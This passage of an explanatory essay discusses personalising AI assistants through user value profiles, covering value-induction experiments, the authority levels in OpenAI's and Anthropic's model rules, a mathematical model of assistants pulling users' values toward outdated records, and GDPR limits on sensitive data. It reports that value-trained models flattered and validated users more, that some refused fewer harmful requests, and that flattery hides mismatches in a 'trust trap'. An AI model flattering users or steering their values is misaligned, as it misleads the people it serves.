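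The test would also have to catch a model that brings up a value where it isn't relevant. Ines doesn't want to read about honesty when she asks for a soup recipe. In PrefEval, the preference mattered to every request, so a model that mentioned jazz in every reply could have scored well. In the PrefDisco experiment described earlier, attempts to personalise often suited users worse than a generic reply did. A test for Ines's profile should therefore mix requests where honesty matters with others where it doesn't.

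### Other effects of adding a value

A model that acts on one value may change in other ways too. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues gave eight openly available models 15 values, one at a time. They told the model to express the value, trained it with DPO on replies that expressed it, or did both. The models then wrote about political issues, and another language model listed the values it found in each text.

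Without further training or an instruction, a version of the Mistral model that its developers had already trained as an assistant expressed the intended value in 2.8 per cent of its texts on average. Further training alone raised this to 4.5 per cent, an instruction alone to 42.9 per cent, and both together to 48.8 per cent. The instruction therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase, whereas in PRISM-X training worked better than an instruction. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues counted how often a value appeared in a text, while PRISM-X asked people which replies they preferred, and people may dislike a reply that clearly expresses a value such as honesty.

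Adding honesty also brought out respect, transparency and fairness, which Ines would probably welcome. Other effects were harder to predict. Models given honesty or empathy refused more harmful requests than before, but those given creativity refused fewer than even the models given violence or deception. All 15 values made the models express more empathy and validate users more, for example by assuring them that their feelings made sense, so someone who asks for honesty could also get more reassurance.

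That last effect may come from something the procedures had in common rather than from the values themselves, since violence and deception had it too. Arora and colleagues compared the models only with the originals. A fairer comparison would have included models given the same amount of training without any particular value. Whatever the cause, a company that adds "honesty" to a user's instructions should also check whether the replies have become more flattering.

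### What users should not be able to set

The company shouldn't act on everything in a profile. If a user's deepest loyalty is to a group that is planning an attack, the assistant must still refuse to help. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM studies, and three colleagues proposed three levels of control in a 2024 article on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalisation. Governments would set limits that nobody can change, the organisation that provides the model would add its own rules, and users would decide what they want within those limits.

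The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, has a similar structure. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Users cannot override the safety rules against helping to make a bomb. But if a user asks the model to roast him, it should generally do so, because the policy against abuse has less authority than his request. According to an earlier OpenAI post, most of the Spec is guidelines that users and developers can override.

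Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude sets "hard constraints" on a few high-stakes behaviours. For example, Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). The constitution explains the reasons behind its other guidance so that Claude can apply that reasoning to cases nobody foresaw. It lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

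Ines's request is clearly acceptable under both documents. Settings that affect other people or the user's grasp of the facts are harder to judge. Even if Ines values loyalty, the assistant shouldn't put false claims in a colleague's reference. A user who distrusts vaccines can reasonably ask for sources or a less preachy tone, but not for a different answer about whether a vaccine is safe. One could object that this gives a company too much say over what counts as a fact. That is partly right where experts disagree, and there the assistant should present the disagreement. Where the evidence is clear, changing the answer to suit each user's values would leave people worse informed and more divided.

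### How a profile can hold someone to the past

Suppose Ines also told the company on her first day that her career comes first. Two years later she has a baby, and she asks the assistant whether to take a job that involves a lot of travel. It recommends the job and gives reasons that appeal to someone who puts her career first.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, change people in ways they can't foresee. They can't know beforehand what the experience will be like, and afterwards they may care about different things. If Paul is right, no sign-up question could have revealed what Ines would value as a mother.

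In July 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, described mathematically how an assistant might slow such changes down. They represent values as positions on numerical scales. V is what the user values, M is the assistant's record of it, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. Leaving out random variation and the influence of other people, the values change at each step as follows:

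change in M = λ × (V − M)

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

Here λ is how quickly the record updates, α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards the record, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. When circumstances change at a steady pace, the user's values eventually lag behind by (α + λ) / (λ × w) steps.

The paper's default settings are 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w. If a step is a week, a user's values would lag her circumstances by 20 weeks without an assistant and 40 weeks with one. Updating the record five times as fast would cut the delay with an assistant to 24 weeks. The worst case is a sign-up answer that nobody ever updates (λ = 0). After a single change in her circumstances, the user would then move only a third of the way from her old values to the ones that now suit her, because the record influences her twice as strongly as experience does.

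A user might not notice that the record is out of date. In this model, users rely on an assistant as long as its record matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their lives. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap", in which the user's values and the record are both out of date. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding any mismatch that does appear.

These equations and simulations use no data from users, and they assume the pull rather than demonstrate it. The experiments on writing assistants make some pull plausible, but its size is unknown. The model also uses α both for how faithfully the assistant acts on the record and for how much it influences the user, though these can vary separately. An assistant could correct Ines tactfully every day without making her care more about tact. It is more likely to influence her by recommending a job that she then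 takes.

The idea that circumstances determine which values are best is also questionable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes have a moral duty to resist what their society is becoming. Their proposed remedy still depends on the idea, because the assistant would weaken its pull and update its record faster when a user's values no longer suit her circumstances. A simulation can calculate when that happens, but a real assistant would have to judge that Ines's values are out of date, and she might reasonably resent that judgement. Faster updates would also follow her passing moods, since people often change their answers when the choice is close. Tomašev and colleagues expect that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

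Some people want their past values to constrain their later choices. A man who is trying to stop gambling might ask the assistant to refuse help with betting, even if he later begs for it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values change should give weight to their past, present and future selves when they decide. A profile that only records old answers gives future selves no weight. But the gambler has deliberately given his past self authority, and the company should record his request as a commitment, along with what it would take to release him from it. Ines made no such commitment when she said her career came first.

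### Ways to keep a profile open

The company can start by letting Ines see her profile. Each entry should include her own words, the question she was answering, the date, who answered, and the situations it covers. She could then see that "career comes first" is two years old and limit or delete it. This is much easier with written profiles than with soft tokens. But showing her the profile isn't enough, because people tend to accept what is written about them, as they did in the choice blindness experiments.

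Expiry dates would prompt the company to ask again. A request for no emoji can stay until Ines changes it. An answer that she found difficult might expire after a few weeks, and a statement about her life as a whole after a year. These periods are guesses that the company would have to test. When an entry expires, the assistant shouldn't just drop it, or Ines might suddenly get flattery instead of honesty. It could keep acting on the entry in small matters but check with her before relying on it for a decision like the one about the job.

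The assistant can also ask when something goes wrong. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that users should work out their values during ordinary use, when a reply doesn't fit. The researchers asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep a diary of such replies. In four workshops of about three hours each, participants then discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which values were at stake.

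One participant, who was planning research with people in mental distress, had asked ChatGPT for advice, and it criticised the plan for avoiding people in the middle of a crisis. After working through cases like this, the participant's group decided that an assistant should help them work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people. A sign-up question about values might have produced the word "care" without showing that, for this group, care ruled out involving people in the middle of a crisis.

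Participants also suggested features such as buttons for marking a reply as misunderstood, sliders for trading one value against another, and a map of where an answer's material came from. Some thought it was legitimate to stop using the model for a task instead of correcting it. One didn't want to learn tricks for writing better instructions, which is a reason to keep all of this optional. Nobody has tested the features, and participants were vague about how some of them would work. All 12 participants came from the researchers' own academic networks.

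Ines's assistant could use a simpler version. When she gives a correction a thumbs-down, it could show her the same correction in gentler words and ask whether she would have preferred that, or whether the correction itself was wrong. It should then ask whether her answer applies beyond this case, and change her profile only if she says it does. To avoid annoying her, it could wait until the second or third such rating before asking, and let her answer "not now".

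### Answers that reveal religion or politics

Some entries need legal protection as well as regular review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or health in a special category, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. For a value profile, the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent, and agreeing to general terms of service isn't enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers data that reveal these things indirectly. A profile that infers a user's religion from her requests for halal recipes therefore needs the same care as one in which she states it. Britain kept these categories after it left the EU, so they also protect the woman in Leeds.

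It isn't always clear what counts as a philosophical belief. A preference for short replies surely doesn't, but someone's reasons for not eating meat might. In 2020, an English employment tribunal ruled that ethical veganism is a protected philosophical belief, although it was applying equality law. The safest course for a company is to treat any question about religion, politics or moral convictions as sensitive. The company can ask for consent next to the question, explain what it will do with the answer, and make sure the assistant works just as well for people who refuse.

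The regulation also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and it gives people the right to see their data and, in many cases, to have them erased. With a written profile, the company can delete the sentence and any copies. If it has trained a model on Ines's ratings, it can delete the ratings and her soft tokens, but the ratings have also changed the parameters all users share. Removing their influence could mean retraining the model, and it isn't settled when the law would require that. A company that wants people to be able to change their minds therefore has good reason to keep convictions in text and use ratings for matters such as length.
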